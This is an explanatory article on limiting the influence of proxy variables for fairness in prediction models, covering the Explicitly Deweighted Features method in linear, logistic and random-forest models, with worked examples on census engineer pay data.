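# Deweighting Features for Fairness: Limiting How Much Chosen Variables Influence a Prediction

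## What does it mean to limit a variable's influence instead of removing it?

Lenders, courts and employers use statistical models to predict such things as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will commit another crime. Law or policy often requires that these predictions not depend on race, sex or age. Deweighting features (input variables) for fairness is one way to get closer to that. The analyst leaves the sensitive characteristic out of the model, identifies the other variables that carry information about it, and keeps them but limits how much they can change the prediction.

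Take the pay of engineers. Matloff and Zhang (2022), in *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML*, set out to predict the incomes of 20,090 programmers and engineers in Silicon Valley, using records from the 2000 US census, without gender bias. Occupation is an obvious variable to use, because pay varies a lot between technical jobs. Unfortunately the mix of jobs also varies between men and women:

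| Census occupation code | Share of men | Share of women | Mean wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.2% | 31.2% | $50,396 |
| 101 | 22.0% | 23.5% | $51,374 |
| 102 | 34.3% | 32.7% | $68,798 |
| 106 | 1.9% | 4.3% | $53,640 |
| 140 | 4.4% | 2.6% | $67,019 |
| 141 | 17.1% | 5.8% | $69,494 |

Men were about three times as likely as women to work in occupation 141, the best paid of the six, and women were more likely than men to work in occupation 100, the worst paid. Suppose a model uses only each person's occupation and predicts the mean wage in that occupation. Its predictions average about $61,000 for men and $58,300 for women, a gap of about $2,700, even though the model doesn't use anyone's sex.

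Y is the outcome, which is income in the pay data, and the prediction is the model's estimate of Y. S is the sensitive attribute, here sex. X is all the other variables, here age, education, occupation and weeks worked. A proxy is a variable in X that carries information about S. The deweighted set, C, contains the variables whose influence the analyst chooses to limit. These are usually proxies, and in the pay example C contains only occupation.

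### Why leaving out S is not enough

The $2,700 gap comes purely from the different mix of jobs, but dropping sex from the model has a further effect. In *dsld*, a software package for teaching the statistics of discrimination, Mittal, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) estimated from the same pay data that men earned $9,634 more than similar women. So the mean wage in occupation 141 is high partly because the work pays well and partly because so many of its workers are men. Without sex in the model, occupation picks up some of the effect that sex would have had.

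This can happen even when every proxy is weak, because many weak proxies together can be informative. Mittal and colleagues also computed a rank correlation between sex and each of the other variables, and the largest, for occupation 141, was only 0.139. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is weak evidence of gender, but a whole browsing history contains many similar clues that together can identify it fairly accurately. With enough such variables, a model trained without S can make essentially the same predictions as a model trained with it.

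The harm proxies do also depends on the outcome data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models on deliberately corrupted versions of seven datasets. They found that having few members of a disadvantaged group in the data mattered less than people usually assume, while proxies combined with outcomes recorded unfairly against that group could matter far more. This fits the pay example, where past wages may reflect discrimination.

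### How analysts score a prediction

Every remedy for proxies risks some accuracy, and what accuracy means depends on the kind of prediction. Regression predicts a number, such as income, while classification predicts a category, such as whether a bank will deny a mortgage. Many classifiers first estimate a probability and then apply a cut-off, often one half.

In both cases an algorithm searches for a rule that fits the training data, which are records with known outcomes. A flexible rule can fit those records closely and still predict badly for new people, so analysts keep some records back and test the model on this held-out data. For the pay data, Matloff and Zhang held out 1,000 people at random, fitted the model on the rest, and averaged the results over 500 such splits.

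The usual measure of regression accuracy in this work is the mean absolute prediction error, which is the average size of the miss, regardless of direction. If a model overshoots one engineer's income by $10,000 and undershoots another's by $30,000, the mean absolute error is $20,000. Matloff and Zhang abbreviate this to MAPE, which elsewhere usually means a percentage error, but theirs is in dollars. With hardly any deweighting, their linear model missed by about $25,600 on average. That is a big miss when mean wages run from $50,000 to $70,000, so small changes in accuracy are changes to a fairly rough forecast.

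For classification, the score is the misclassification rate, the share of held-out cases that the model puts in the wrong category. A useless model can still have a low rate. If a bank denies one application in ten, a model that predicts approval for everybody has a misclassification rate of only 10%.

### Keep it, remove it or limit it

An analyst who has found a proxy can keep it unchanged. This gives the full model, which uses every variable except S. It uses all of the proxy's information about Y but does not reduce the dependence on S.

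Removing the proxy gives the reduced model, which is the same model without the variables in C. This remedy is popular and very easy to explain to a regulator. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes it as the typical practice in regulated fields such as lending, where institutions often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables." But proxies are often useful. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021) notes that in classification, a proxy may also hold information that accurate predictions need. Removing occupation from the pay model means ignoring a $19,000 difference in mean wage between occupations 100 and 141, most of which may have nothing to do with sex. The reduced model may still use information about sex, because age, education and weeks worked remain in it and can carry some.

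Limiting the proxy sits between these two. Go back to the simple model that predicts the mean wage in each occupation, and suppose the analyst pulls all six predictions halfway towards the overall average. Moving from occupation 100 to occupation 141 now raises the prediction by about $9,500 instead of $19,000. The average gap between men and women also halves, from about $2,700 to about $1,350. In exchange, the model now predicts too little for people in well-paid occupations and too much for people in badly paid ones. Pulling the predictions a quarter of the way, or nine tenths, gives other mixtures of the same gain and loss. Keeping and removing the variable are the two ends of this dial. (In a model with several variables the arithmetic is messier, because the other variables can take over some of the work that occupation was doing.)

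Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, gives a rare direct comparison of keeping, removing and limiting a variable on real data, though with a different way of limiting it. The task was to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000. Education was the proxy for the sensitive attribute, membership of the census category "some other race alone". That group made up about 12% of the sample but 29% of the people in the education band where it was most concentrated. Sharma measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma then trained a small neural network to adjust each person's education value so that it was a weaker predictor of group membership. A moderate adjustment cut the peak concentration from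 29% to 16% and kept 77% of the accuracy that education had added. A weaker adjustment kept 89% of it, and a stronger one kept 51%.

So a middle option exists in practice, and an analyst can greatly reduce what a proxy reveals while keeping most of its usefulness. But in this example, keeping the proxy could add at most 0.009 to the AUC. When other variables can replace most of what a proxy contributes, removing it barely reduces accuracy, and the case for a more elaborate treatment is weak. Limiting a proxy also has to be justified in a way that accuracy scores don't measure. The analyst is still knowingly using a variable that carries information about S and has to defend how much influence it keeps, whereas removing it would have needed no defence.

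### Which kind of fairness?

Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of S. For example, loan approval rates must be the same in every group, and predicted pay must have the same distribution for men and women. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections from earlier work. First, a lender can comply by choosing carefully in one group and approving unqualified applicants in another, as long as the approval rates match. Second, if the outcome itself differs between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect prediction.

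Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, which requires predictions to be independent of S among people who have the same actual outcome. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would repay a loan, and a lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those 140 people. The approval rates of 80% and 60% violate demographic parity, but equalized odds holds because everyone who would repay gets a loan and nobody who would default does. The weakness of equalized odds is that the recorded outcome may itself be unfair. If an employer has underpaid women for years, a model that exactly reproduces those wages satisfies equalized odds, but few people would call it fair.

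American employment law has its own test, which the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, stated in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996). Cathy Carson, a white employee fired by a white supervisor, argued that Bethlehem Steel had dismissed her because of her race. The court said the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had remained the same."

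Matloff and Zhang name this legal test as their target, but the condition they write down is demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of S. The two are not equivalent. Any model without S gives identical predictions for a man and a woman with the same occupation, age, education and weeks worked, with or without deweighting. The full model therefore already passes the everything-else-the-same test, read literally, and deweighting adds nothing. Deweighting does change the gap between predictions for men as a group and women as a group, so demographic parity better describes its aim, although it aims only to get closer to parity. Matloff and Zhang regard full independence as achievable only under very restrictive assumptions.

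### Where the idea came from

Statisticians were limiting the influence of variables to improve accuracy long before anyone did so for fairness. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients of a linear model, which makes the estimates more stable and tends to improve predictions. Some software for random forests, which combine many decision trees, lets users make chosen variables less likely to enter a tree. Nearest-neighbour methods, which predict a person's outcome from the outcomes of similar people, can give some variables less weight when measuring similarity. Researchers also developed a version of the support vector machine, another standard classifier, that weights its variables, and used it to classify images.

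Matloff, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, and Zhang, then an undergraduate there, applied the same tools to proxies and called the result Explicitly Deweighted Features (EDF). The deweighting is "explicit" because the user sets its amount by hand, with a separate value for each variable in C if desired. Their general rule is to restrict how much the variables in C influence the prediction, whatever the algorithm. The setting is a penalty in linear models and support vector machines, where a larger value means less influence, and a weight in forests and nearest neighbours, where a smaller value means less influence. Matloff and Zhang (2023), in the talk *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair Machine Learning*, describe the setting as a "slider" between fairness and accuracy.

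They wanted such a method for three reasons. First, they found much of the existing work on fair prediction highly complex and wanted something simple to explain and use. Matloff has served as an expert witness in discrimination cases, and they had juries in mind when they proposed measuring the remaining dependence with a single number, a squared correlation. Second, they wanted a method compatible with many standard algorithms, since a lot of earlier proposals work with only one. Third, they wanted to avoid using S in training, partly because the law may forbid it. An analyst who knows that engineering jobs differ by sex can deweight occupation without data on any engineer's sex.

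A firm that holds no data on S can still apply EDF to proxies it already suspects, but it has no direct way of finding out how much the predictions still depend on S. Matloff and Zhang's squared correlation, which measures that dependence, requires data on S. So does their method of looking for candidates for C in two of their experiments, on reoffending and on mortgage denials, where they checked which variables best predicted race.

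## How is influence limited in a linear or logistic regression?

A linear regression predicts Y by multiplying each variable by a number, its coefficient, and adding up the results. Limiting a variable's influence means moving its coefficient closer to zero. EDF does this by changing the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises.

Write X for the training data, with one row per person and one column per variable, Y for the column of outcomes, and b for the list of coefficients. The predictions are then Xb. Least squares picks the b that minimises ||Y − Xb||², the sum of the squared errors, and the answer is

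b = (X'X)⁻¹X'Y

Here X' is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ⁻¹ marks a matrix inverse, the counterpart of dividing. The inverse becomes unstable when some variables nearly duplicate others, because many different sets of coefficients then fit the data almost equally well. Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970, deals with this by putting a price on large coefficients. It minimises ||Y − Xb||² + λ||b||², where ||b||² is the sum of the squared coefficients and λ is the price. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, gives the solution as

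b = (X'X + λI)⁻¹X'Y

where I is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes this as accepting a little bias, since the coefficients come out too small on average, for what may be a large fall in variance.

### Penalising only the proxies

Ordinary ridge shrinks every coefficient, including those of variables that have nothing to do with S. Matloff and Zhang replace the single λ with a separate penalty for each variable and set it to zero outside C. Let D be a diagonal matrix with one entry dᵢ per variable, where dᵢ = 0 for every variable outside C. EDF minimises

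||Y − Xb||² + ||Db||²

The second term is the sum of dᵢ²bᵢ², so the penalty on variable i is δᵢ = dᵢ². At the minimum the derivative with respect to b is zero:

−2X'(Y − Xb) + 2D²b = 0

Rearranging gives (X'X + D²)b = X'Y, and so

b = (X'X + D²)⁻¹X'Y

Matloff and Zhang reach the same result in more steps. They rescale the variables so that the problem becomes ordinary ridge regression, solve it, undo the rescaling, and let the penalties outside C go to zero. The algebra is old. *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression* notes that Hoerl and Kennard considered a separate penalty for each variable in 1970. Matloff and Zhang's new contribution is to use the penalties for fairness and put them only on proxies.

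The same coefficients also minimise ||Y − Xb||² subject to the cap Σ(dᵢbᵢ)² ≤ γ, where γ is the value of the sum at the penalised solution. If some other b within that cap had a smaller squared error, it would also have a smaller sum of squared error and penalty, which contradicts the penalised solution being the minimum. The cap applies to the weighted total over C, so one proxy can use up most of it. An analyst who sets the penalties learns γ only after fitting the model.

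### With one proxy, EDF averages two models

When C contains a single variable, EDF's prediction for any person is a weighted average of the full and reduced models' predictions.

To prove this, let c be the column for the proxy, β its coefficient and δ its penalty. Let Z hold all the other columns, including the column of ones for the intercept. Define M = I − Z(Z'Z)⁻¹Z'. Multiplying a column by M gives the residuals from a least-squares regression of that column on Z.

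Suppose for a moment that β is fixed. The best coefficients for Z are then the ones from regressing Y − βc on Z. These equal g − βh, where g contains the reduced model's coefficients (Y regressed on Z) and h contains the coefficients from regressing c on Z. The remaining errors are MY − βMc, so β has to minimise

||MY − βMc||² + δβ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = c'MY / (c'Mc + δ)

With δ = 0 this is the full model's coefficient, β_full = c'MY / c'Mc. Dividing one by the other,

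β = s β_full, where s = c'Mc / (c'Mc + δ)

The other coefficients are g − sβ_full h, which equals s(g − β_full h) + (1 − s)g. The first bracket holds the full model's coefficients on Z, and g holds the reduced model's. So every coefficient in the EDF model, including the proxy's, is s times its value in the full model plus (1 − s) times its value in the reduced model, where the proxy's value is zero. Predictions are linear in the coefficients, so

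EDF prediction = s × full prediction + (1 − s) × reduced prediction

This holds for new people as well as for those in the training data. An analyst with one proxy could skip the penalty, fit two ordinary regressions and mix their predictions in the proportion s. Since s runs from 0 to 1, it is much easier to explain to a jury than a penalty of 5,625.

The average gap between two groups' predictions must also be a mixture: s times the full model's gap plus (1 − s) times the reduced model's. It moves in a straight line as s falls. (The line usually slopes down, but where the reduced model has the larger gap, it slopes up.) Accuracy behaves differently. The full model's errors on the training data are uncorrelated with everything built from its variables, so the squared errors add up simply:

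EDF squared error = full squared error + (1 − s)² × ||full predictions − reduced predictions||²

The increase in squared error grows with the square of the distance moved toward the reduced model. Moving a tenth of the way gives a tenth of the available change in the gap and adds a hundredth of the squared error that moving all the way would add.

### A worked example

Let c be the proxy and x another variable. The variables c, x and S each have variance 1, and each pair has correlation 0.5. The outcome is Y = c + x + noise, where the noise is unrelated to c, x and S. The sample is large enough to ignore estimation error.

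The full model has coefficients of 1 on c and 1 on x. In the reduced model, x has a coefficient of 1.5, because x carries some information about the missing c: regressing c on x gives 0.5, and the model adds that to x's own effect of 1. The rest follows by averaging:

| s | Coefficient on c | Coefficient on x | Covariance with S | Added squared error | Squared correlation with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
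| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.975 | 0.0075 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0.1875 | 0.314 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.250 |

Shrinking c's coefficient reduces accuracy only slightly at first. Halving it achieves half of the possible fall in covariance with a quarter of the possible loss in accuracy.

However, removing c entirely only cuts the covariance from 1 to 0.75, because x's coefficient rises and partly compensates. If that coefficient had stayed at 1, the covariance would have fallen to 0.5, so the increase undoes half of the reduction. In the extreme case where x is an exact copy of c and is not in C, the full and reduced models make identical predictions, and penalizing c doesn't change them.

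The last column complicates the claim that the first steps of deweighting improve fairness with little loss of accuracy. Covariance tracks the gap between groups in the units of Y, such as dollars. Matloff and Zhang's squared correlation, ρ², also divides by the spread of the predictions, which shrinks as c is deweighted. The early steps therefore barely reduce ρ² here (from 0.3333 to 0.3327 at s = 0.9), and most of the fall comes in the second half of the range. This example is unfavourable because c + x is the best linear predictor of S as well as of Y, so ρ² starts at its maximum. Still, an analyst who judges deweighting by ρ² may not find the first steps worthwhile.

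With several variables in C, the straight line generally becomes a curve. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) gives the shrinkage factor for ordinary ridge as v²/(v² + λ), where v² is the variation in the data along a particular combination of variables. The same factor applies to EDF with equal penalties, except that v² includes only the variation that the variables outside C cannot explain. Combinations with little of this variation shrink first. The extremes of the penalty still give the full model and the reduced model, but at intermediate penalties some proxies may have lost most of their influence while others have kept most of theirs.

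### A penalty means nothing without the sample size

In the formula for s, the penalty δ competes with c'Mc, which is a sum over all the people in the training data and grows with their number. The EDF software standardises the variables, which means that it subtracts each variable's mean and divides by its standard deviation. For a standardised variable that is uncorrelated with the others, c'Mc is practically equal to n, the number of rows, and

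s = n / (n + δ)

In the pay data, 19,090 people remain for training after the holdout. At that size, the penalties in Matloff and Zhang's experiment do the following to an uncorrelated variable:

| Penalty | Share of the coefficient kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% |
| 625 | 97% |
| 5,625 | 77% |
| 15,625 | 55% |

So even the largest penalty tested in the paper leaves more than half of the coefficient. Halving the coefficient takes a penalty of 19,090, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 172,000. With only 1,000 rows, a penalty of 15,625 would leave 6%.

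The software's examples use far smaller penalties. In *dsldEDFFair Wrappers*, the help page for the dsld package's version of EDF, Matloff, Mittal and Tran (2025) train a linear model on 70% of the same pay data, with penalties of 0.4 on occupation and 0.2 on age. By the formula, an uncorrelated variable with a penalty of 0.4 keeps 99.997% of its coefficient. According to a comment in the example, the call also works for nearest neighbours and forests. It does run for them, but the setting there is a weight, so 0.4 would noticeably limit a variable's influence.

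Matloff and Zhang (2022), in *EDFfair*, the guide to their original package, show how a single random split of the data can mislead. When they raised the penalty on occupation from 0.2 to 1 in a single split, ρ² fell from 0.198 to 0.186. But with the penalty still at 1, ρ² averaged 0.224 over 100 splits, and they concluded that the single run had been too optimistic. Both penalties are so close to zero that the difference between the first two runs was little more than chance variation from the split.

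A better convention is to divide the penalty by the number of rows. The R package glmnet, a standard tool for penalised regression, does this. In R-universe's *An Introduction to glmnet*, the objective averages the loss over the data before adding the penalty, so a given setting keeps roughly the same meaning as the dataset grows. An EDF user can get the same effect by choosing s first and working backwards:

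δ = n(1 − R²)(1 − s)/s

Here R² is the share of the proxy's variance that the other variables explain. c'Mc includes only the unexplained part, so it shrinks as R² rises. If the other variables explain half of the proxy's variance, a penalty of 15,625 in the pay data leaves 38% of the coefficient instead of 55%.

Because ridge regression tends to improve predictions, Matloff and Zhang suggest that a little deweighting might improve fairness without reducing accuracy, and might even improve both. For a single uncorrelated variable, the penalty that minimises the expected squared error on new people is σ²/β², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and β is the true coefficient. Suppose that incomes scatter around the best prediction with a standard deviation of $32,000, and that a one-standard-deviation change in the proxy changes expected income by $5,000. The best penalty for accuracy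 is then about 41, which keeps 99.8% of the coefficient. Penalties large enough to matter for fairness are hundreds of times larger, so any gain in accuracy from deweighting is tiny in a dataset of this size. The gain can be larger in small samples with many variables.

### Categories shrink towards whichever one the software leaves out

Occupation in the pay data is a category, so it must be converted to numbers for a regression. The usual method is to add a column for every occupation except one, containing 1 for people who have that job and 0 for everyone else. The omitted occupation needs no column because its value follows from the others. Each coefficient then measures the difference between an occupation and the omitted one, so penalising the coefficients pulls every occupation towards the omitted one. The choice of which occupation to omit therefore changes the predictions, unlike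 in ordinary least squares.

The choice of which occupation has no column affects how much a penalty shrinks the predicted pay gap, though nothing about fairness or the labour market justifies the difference. For example, suppose three equally common occupations pay $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000 on average, the model has no other variables, and the penalty is 1.5 times the number of rows. If the middle occupation has no column, the predictions become $55,000, $60,000 and $65,000, and the gap between the best and worst paid falls from $20,000 to $10,000. If the best-paid occupation has no column, the predictions become $56,250, $61,250 and $62,500, and the gap falls to $6,250.

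The dsld software leaves out the last category in its ordering. Of the six occupation codes, this is 141, the best paid and most disproportionately male. An analyst can avoid the problem by keeping a column for every category and penalising all their coefficients, which pulls them towards a common centre. With the redundant column, ordinary least squares would have no unique solution, but the penalty ensures there is one.

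Mixing the full and reduced models also works, since neither model's predictions depend on which category is omitted. With a single proxy, this is the same as EDF, as shown above. With several columns, it corresponds to a more general ridge penalty, which *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) writes as λb'Qb, where the matrix Q can penalize coefficients jointly instead of separately. In the three-occupation example, an equal mixture gives a gap of $10,000 whichever occupation the software omits.

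A penalty's effect also depends on how the columns are scaled. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (2025) lists several alternatives to standardising, including min-max scaling, which leaves a column of zeros and ones unchanged. Suppose one occupation employs 2% of 19,090 people, another employs 34%, and their columns are uncorrelated. Without standardising, a penalty of 625 shrinks the rare occupation's coefficient to about 37% of its unpenalised value and the common one's to 87%. With standardising, it shrinks both to 97%. Standardising, as the software does, is therefore sensible for categories, and a user who moves a penalty to other software needs to check how that software scales the data.

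### Artificial rows, and why the outcome should be centred

Ordinary regression software can fit EDF. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) credits Marquardt (1970) with observing that ridge regression is least squares on a dataset with fictitious observations added. For EDF, the analyst adds one row per variable. The row for variable i has dᵢ in that variable's column, zeros in the other columns and an outcome of 0. The model's prediction for this row is dᵢbᵢ, so the squared error is dᵢ²bᵢ², which is exactly the penalty on that variable. In their 2023 talk, Matloff and Zhang tell users to add the rows and then "run lm() as usual", where lm() is R's ordinary regression function.

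But lm() includes an intercept, b₀, by default. The prediction for an artificial row is then b₀ + dᵢbᵢ, so the row adds (b₀ + dᵢbᵢ)² to the sum of squared errors. This term is zero when bᵢ is −b₀/dᵢ rather than 0. Hastie avoids this by first centring the variables and the outcome, which makes the intercept zero.

The dsld code standardises the variables but leaves the outcome as it is, adds rows with an outcome of 0, and fits the regression with an intercept. In the pay data, each row for a proxy therefore describes an engineer who is average in everything but that proxy and earns nothing. For one uncorrelated proxy, the coefficient becomes approximately

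b = s β_full − (1 − s) b₀/d

With standardised variables, the intercept is close to the average income, roughly $60,000. At a penalty of 15,625, d is 125, so the target is −$480 and the proxy's coefficient ends up about $216 per standard deviation too low. This is close to the worst case, since the error at this sample size cannot exceed b₀/(2√n), or about $217. An error of that size hardly matters for a coefficient of several thousand dollars.

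The error could be large in small samples; with 500 rows, it is over $1,300 in the worst case. It always lowers the coefficient, so positive coefficients shrink more than the analyst intended, negative ones shrink less, and a proxy with no effect gets a negative coefficient. The rows for variables outside C, which contain only zeros, also lower the intercept slightly.

Subtracting the mean from Y before adding the rows fixes this problem, as does putting a zero in the intercept column of each artificial row. *Adaptive Noisy Data Augmentation for Regularized Estimation and Inference* (2022) develops a different scheme based on random artificial data. It sets the artificial outcomes to the sample mean, which would solve most of the problem here too.

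### Logistic regression needs a real penalty

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a defendant reoffends, the usual linear model is logistic regression. It predicts the log-odds of a yes, log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where p is the probability of a yes. Fitting maximises the log-likelihood, ℓ(b), which is higher when the model gives higher probabilities to the outcomes that occurred. No closed formula exists for the coefficients, so the software searches for them step by step.

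Ridge carries over directly. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues (2020), in *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation*, subtract half of λ times the sum of squared coefficients from the log-likelihood, leaving the intercept unpenalised. The matching version of EDF maximises

ℓ(b) − ½ Σ δᵢbᵢ²

with δᵢ = 0 outside C. Matloff and Zhang mention a penalty of this sort as a possibility, but they also propose something simpler, which is to add the same artificial rows as in the linear case. They call this approach "ad hoc" and say that they are still investigating how well it works. It is what the dsld software does, with every artificial row labelled "no".

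In a logistic regression, this doesn't shrink coefficients towards zero. A row with an outcome of 0 in a linear regression fits perfectly when its prediction is also 0, but a row with the outcome "no" in a logistic regression always fits better when its predicted probability is lower. The row for variable i adds −log(1 + exp(b₀ + dᵢbᵢ)) to the log-likelihood, which keeps rising as bᵢ becomes more negative. So the row pushes a positive coefficient down towards zero, as intended, but pushes a negative coefficient further from zero, which gives the proxy more influence.

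The push is also weak. It is at most d, the square root of the penalty, whereas a real penalty pulls with a strength of δ times the coefficient. Suppose a dataset has 19,090 rows, predicted probabilities near one half, and a standardised, uncorrelated proxy with a coefficient of 0.5. A real penalty of 15,625 shrinks the coefficient to roughly 0.12, while the artificial row shrinks it to about 0.47. If the coefficient starts at −0.5, the real penalty shrinks it to about −0.12, but the artificial row leaves it at −0.5 because the model already gives that row a probability of practically zero. No setting, however large, leads to the reduced model for such a proxy.

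The result also depends on which outcome is coded as "yes". Predicting mortgage approval instead of denial reverses the sign of every coefficient, which changes which proxies the added rows restrict. In the 2023 talk, Matloff and Zhang fitted a logistic model of reoffending with penalties of 0.8 on a commercial risk score, gender, number of prior offences and age. These penalties add one artificial non-reoffender per variable, which has almost no effect in a dataset of reasonable size.

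Artificial rows can work in logistic regression if they come in pairs. For each variable, Šinkovec and colleagues add a "yes" row and a "no" row, both with the same small value in that variable's column, zeros in the others, and a large weight. When the coefficient is zero, the two rows' effects on it cancel. When it isn't, the row the model predicts wrongly always raises the loss more than the other row lowers it, so the pair pulls the coefficient back towards zero from either side. As in the linear case, the intercept column has to be zero in these rows, or the pair would pull the coefficient towards the wrong value.

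*Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) discusses a closely related penalty in medical prediction, the log-F prior, which a modeller can apply to chosen predictors only. It has the same effect as adding m/2 "yes" rows and m/2 "no" rows to the data, each with a 1 in the predictor's column and zeros everywhere else. Sadatsafavi and Riley also translate m into a range for the odds ratio, which is the factor by which one unit of the predictor multiplies the odds. For m = 1, the prior puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 1/648 and 648. For m = 5, the range is 1/7.1 to 7.1. An analyst deweighting a proxy could state the intended limit in the same way, although a large sample can still override it.

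The simplest option is to use software that maximises the penalised likelihood directly. In glmnet, the user can give each variable a penalty factor that multiplies λ, and a factor of zero leaves the variable unpenalised. Choosing a ridge penalty and setting the factors to zero for variables outside C gives the logistic version of EDF without artificial rows. However, glmnet rescales the factors so that they add up to the number of variables. If two out of ten variables have a factor of 1 and the others have 0, each 1 becomes a 5, so the penalty on those two variables is five times what the user entered.

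With a real penalty, the fit can again range from the full model to the reduced model, because a very large penalty takes the proxy's coefficient to zero. Between these extremes, the averaging result applies to the log-odds and is only approximate, because how much information each person adds to the fit depends on their predicted probability, which changes with the penalty. An analyst who wants the exact version can average the log-odds from the full and reduced models.

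## How is influence limited in random forests and boosted trees?

A decision tree sorts people into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is over 40, and predicts each person's outcome as the average for their group. A variable affects the predictions only through the questions that use it. Trees have no coefficients for a penalty to shrink, as linear regression does, so the tree versions of deweighting make questions that use the chosen variable rarer.

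### How a tree chooses a split

A node is a group of people that the algorithm is about to divide. At each node the algorithm tries every variable and every cut-off, and keeps the split with the largest gain, which is the fall in squared error when each new group gets its own average as its prediction. If a split divides n people into groups of n₁ and n₂ with average outcomes m₁ and m₂, then

gain = (n₁n₂/n)(m₁ − m₂)²

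EDF uses the R package ranger for forests. For yes-or-no outcomes, ranger measures gain with the Gini index by default. The index is based on the chance that two random members of a group have different outcomes, and it ranks splits in the same order as squared error does when yes is coded as 1 and no as 0.

A simplified version of the pay data has only two jobs, equally common, that pay $50,000 and $69,000 on average. Half of the engineers in each job are older and earn $5,000 more than their younger colleagues. The gains from splitting on occupation and on age are proportional to 19² = 361 and 5² = 25, so the algorithm splits on occupation first. It then splits each job by age and ends with four groups.

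A single large tree fits the noise in its training data too closely. A random forest grows many trees, each on a random sample of the people, and averages their predictions. It also restricts each node to a random subset of the variables, which makes the trees less alike, so more of their errors cancel. By default, ranger grows 500 trees and considers √p variables per node, rounded down, where p is the number of variables, so it considers three when there are ten.

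### EDF lowers the chance of being considered

In a random forest, Matloff and Zhang deweight the variables in C by making them less likely to enter these random subsets. They use ranger's split.select.weights option, which takes a weight between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means no deweighting. Their software, dsld, converts categories to columns, as it does for regression, and passes the user's weights to the forest.

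At each node, the forest then draws its subset using the weights, finds the best cut-off for each variable in the subset, and splits on the variable with the largest gain. The weight affects only the draw, so if occupation and age both enter the subset in the simplified pay data, occupation gives the larger gain, 361 against 25, whether its weight is 1 or 0.01. The predictions on either side of the split differ by the full $19,000.

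Suppose there are ten variables, the forest considers three per node, and one variable has weight w while the other nine have weight 1. The manual for ranger confirms that the software rescales the weights into selection probabilities, though it doesn't spell out how several variables are drawn for the same node. If the software draws them one at a time without repeats, the chance that the deweighted variable misses the subset is

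9/(9 + w) × 8/(8 + w) × 7/(7 + w)

Each node makes a new draw. If the variable misses one subset with probability q, it misses k subsets in a row with probability qᵏ. The table gives the chance that the forest considers the variable at least once:

| Weight | 1 node | 3 nodes | 10 nodes | 20 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
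| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

A path of ten nodes is realistic. By default, EDF stops splitting groups of fewer than 10 people, so a balanced tree grown on the 19,090 engineers in the training data has about eleven splits on each path.

If a strong yes-or-no proxy is unrelated to the other variables, one split on it anywhere along a person's path gives their prediction the proxy's full effect. The ten-node column is therefore also roughly the share of that effect that survives in the forest's average. Halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 only cuts the share from 97% to 84%. A weight of 0.2 cuts it to about half, and a weight of 0.01 nearly eliminates it. The smallest weight in Matloff and Zhang's forest for mortgage denials was 0.3, which would leave 67% in this example. The smallest in their forest for reoffending was 0.01.

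Deep trees weaken the deweighting in another way. When the proxy is not in the random subset of candidate variables and the candidates are useless, the algorithm usually still has to split on one of them. Ishwaran (2014) showed in *The effect of splitting on random forests* that splits on such noisy variables tend to fall near the edge of the variable's range. Such a split leaves most people in one large group, so the tree can recover further down. This helps accuracy, but it also gives the proxy another chance to be used at the next node, with nearly all the data still available.

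The number of variables considered per node matters as much as the weight. If an analyst raises it to ten in this example, every node considers every variable and the weights have no effect. Tuning this number for accuracy can therefore undo the deweighting even if the weights stay the same.

### When C contains most of the strong variables

For their reoffending forest, Matloff and Zhang put the same four variables in C as for their logistic model. Suppose that four of ten variables are in C, each with a weight of 0.1. A node considers at least one of them with probability 0.21, and at least one node on a path of ten does so with probability 0.91. For a single deweighted variable, the figures were 0.04 and 0.31. If these four are also the strongest predictors, the algorithm will split on one of them almost every time a node considers any. The set as a whole therefore loses much less influence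 than each variable does.

If eight of the ten variables are in C, a node that considers three variables must include at least one from C, however small the nonzero weights are, because only two variables are outside C. If all ten are in C with the same weight, the rescaling cancels the weights and the forest is the same as one without deweighting. In linear regression, by contrast, a large enough penalty shrinks every coefficient in C, however many there are. The weights in a forest only move influence from some variables to others, so the analyst needs useful variables outside C.

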